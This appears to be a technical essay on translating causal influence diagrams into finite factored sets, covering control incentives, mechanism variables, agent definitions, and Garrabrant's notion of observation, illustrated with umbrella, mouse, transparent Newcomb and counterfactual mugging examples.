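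This proof doesn't work if the decision affects the utility only through other variables. The utility's table then has no separate rows for each action, so changing the payoff of one action may also change the payoff of d. The original completeness proof handles such diagrams by choosing convenient functions for the nodes along a path. But we can't choose the function that defines an average, so the general case needs a new construction.

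### Controlling an average

Control is harder to extend, because it isn't always clear what it means to control a derived variable. Suppose a recommender influences the opinions of two users, each measured from 0 to 10, and earns a reward that depends on the gap between those opinions. The average opinion and the gap have the same history, so if we applied the last condition in the table to derived variables, we would have to treat the two alike, although the reward depends only on the gap.

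The definition of an instrumental control incentive doesn't settle the matter either, because it involves changing only the average. Opinions of 5 and 5 have the same average as opinions of 0 and 10 but a different gap, so the result of "setting the average to 5" is undefined.

This difficulty goes away if the average is counterfactable relative to the reward, as it is when the reward depends only on the average and some independent noise. One can then show that the recommender may have such an incentive by fixing one user's opinion and letting the other's vary with the decision, so that the average varies with it too. For other derived variables, one would have to find a suitable arrangement each time or prove that one always exists.

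### What an optimal policy depends on

The translation includes every policy but nothing that makes the agent choose a good one. This doesn't matter much when the agent can see the weather, since matching the umbrella choice to the weather is optimal whatever the probability of rain. If the agent is instead in a windowless room, D has a single factor, and taking the umbrella is best if the probability of rain is above one half.

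Suppose one person decides whether to take an umbrella based on the probability of rain, and another always takes one out of habit. In a wet climate they behave identically, but if the climate became dry, only the first would leave the umbrella at home. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the first is therefore an agent and the second is not. Yet both have the same factored space, with the weather and the umbrella as independent factors. How the best policy varies with the probability of rain is a relation between distributions, so it isn't a property of any single world in the set.

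Optimal behaviour also makes it harder to infer a factored space from data. If the agent sees the weather and always matches it, only two of the four combinations of S and D ever occur. The decision and the weather then look like the same variable, and the utility looks like a constant. In causal discovery terms, the distribution is not generic. The agent chooses its policy to reach such a distribution, so the usual argument that these distributions can be ignored because they have zero volume does not apply.

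### Adding mechanisms as factors

One possible repair is to add mechanism variables, which are nodes that represent how other variables are set. Suppose the climate is a factor with two values, dry and wet, and the probability of rain is 0.2 in a dry climate and 0.8 in a wet one. Rain gets one factor for each climate. The adaptable agent knows the climate and takes an umbrella only if the climate is wet, so the history of its decision contains the climate. The history of the habitual person's decision contains only the habit, so the space now distinguishes the two. If the two climates are equally likely, the agent is right 80 per cent of the time and the habitual person 50 per cent.

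An agent's decision rule can't be a factor, because factors are independent and the rule depends on how the rest of the world works. If every mechanism were a factor, the agent wouldn't adapt its rule to changes in the other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues point out that many machine learning methods assume that mechanisms are independent, so these methods may not suit data from human societies or from reinforcement learning agents in training.

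We therefore have to write the rule as a function of the other mechanisms. The factored set doesn't supply that function, so someone has to work out the best response or find it by experiment. The original problem returns if the agent is unsure of the climate, because its policy again depends on the probability of a factor. If the climate is wet with probability r, the probability of rain is 0.2 + 0.6r, and the agent should take an umbrella when r is above one half. Kenton and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that agents can adapt to whatever mechanisms the experimenter sets.

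Even with the correct function, histories omit some of what a mechanised graph contains. In the mouse example, suppose the ice makes the mouse's position match its choice with probability 0.25 or 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 or 0.9. The best rule is to go right if both probabilities are high or both are low, and left otherwise. The rule's history contains both mechanisms, and the rule would be the same if we exchanged them. We can't tell from the history that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about the ice only as a means. For that, we still need the order of the ordinary variables and the experiments that cut off their effects.

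Games lose more when translated into factored sets, because a factored set can't contain a loop like the one between the worker's and the firm's decision rules. We could add a factor that picks one of the two equilibria described earlier, but each side's rule would then determine the other's, which makes them the same variable. The set would contain no information about what the firm would do if only the worker's rule changed.

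For a single agent, though, the absence of loops may help. Garrabrant proposes separating the effects of a decision from the agent's model of them, because the effects can seem to come before the decision when the agent considers them in choosing. If the model is a coarser version of the world after the decision, it can come before the decision, and the decision can come before the full effects. In the mouse example, the chances of slipping and of finding the cheese on the right come no later than the mouse's decision rule. The rule comes strictly before the mouse's final position, which also depends on whether it actually slips. The arrows that Kenton and colleagues draw from the mechanisms of later variables to the decision rule therefore don't require influence from the future.

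### Information links and observation

An influence diagram represents observation by an arrow into the decision. Garrabrant defines it without arrows, using three things: the agent's options A, an event E, and a variable W that records everything the agent cares about. A observes E with respect to W if

1. A is structurally independent of whether E happens, and
2. A is structurally independent of W given that E does not happen.

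The first condition means that the agent's choice doesn't affect whether E happens. The second means that if E doesn't happen, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The agent can therefore safely choose as if E were true, though the definition doesn't imply that it is.

In the umbrella example, D₁ observes the event that it rains, because it is a separate factor from the weather and has no effect on the utility on dry days. Similarly, D₀ observes the event that it is dry. Garrabrant says that an agent observes a whole variable if its options are independent of the variable and can be split into parts, roughly one subagent for each value, that each satisfy the second condition. The policy table splits into D₀ and D₁ in this way, so it observes the weather.

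The same argument works for any translated diagram with one decision. The agent's observations are never downstream of its decision, so their histories contain no part of the policy table. The table's row for observations o has no effect when the agent sees something else. So every information link in such a diagram satisfies Garrabrant's definition, provided we take the agent's options to be its policy. If we used the action D instead, the first condition would fail, because an action that responds to the weather is not independent of it.

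The converse fails in two well-known thought experiments, where an agent sees something but doesn't observe it in Garrabrant's sense. In transparent Newcomb, which he credits to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, an agent faces two transparent boxes. The small one contains $1,000. The large one contains $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and is empty otherwise. The agent looks at the boxes and takes either the large one or both.

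The policy table has one factor for what the agent does if the large box is full and another for what it does if the box is empty. Whether the box is full depends on the factor for the full case, which violates the first condition. An ordinary influence diagram would have an information link from the contents to the decision and treat the contents as given. Taking both boxes then adds $1,000 whatever the large box contains, so the diagram's optimal policy is always to take both. An agent with that policy finds the large box empty and gets $1,000, while an agent that takes only the large box when it is full gets $1,000,000.

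In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns the result of the toss before deciding whether to pay. The first condition holds this time because the agent cannot influence the coin, but the second fails because the agent's money on heads depends on what it would have done on tails.

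An agent that has just seen tails loses $100 by paying and gains nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. People disagree about whether the agent should pay. Garrabrant's definition makes explicit the assumption behind refusing, which is that the worlds where the coin landed heads no longer matter to the choice, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

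A modeller who draws an information link assumes that the agent can choose the best action for each observation separately. The agent can do this in the umbrella example because each row of the policy table appears in only one term of the expected utility. In counterfactual mugging, the row for tails appears in both terms, so the agent can't choose that action by considering tails alone. A modeller can handle both puzzles by making the whole policy a single decision with arrows to whatever the predictor controls, but the diagram then has no information link.

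Garrabrant suggests that agents might also use structural independence as a simplifying assumption. An agent that sees a coin land heads might assume that its decision has no effect on the worlds where the coin landed tails, even if this is only approximately true. How good the approximation has to be depends on the stakes. If the predictor in counterfactual mugging is right only 51 per cent of the time, whatever the agent's policy, paying is still the better policy in advance. It is worth 0.5 × 0.51 × 10,000 − 50 = $2,500 on average, while refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.49 × 10,000 = $2,450.
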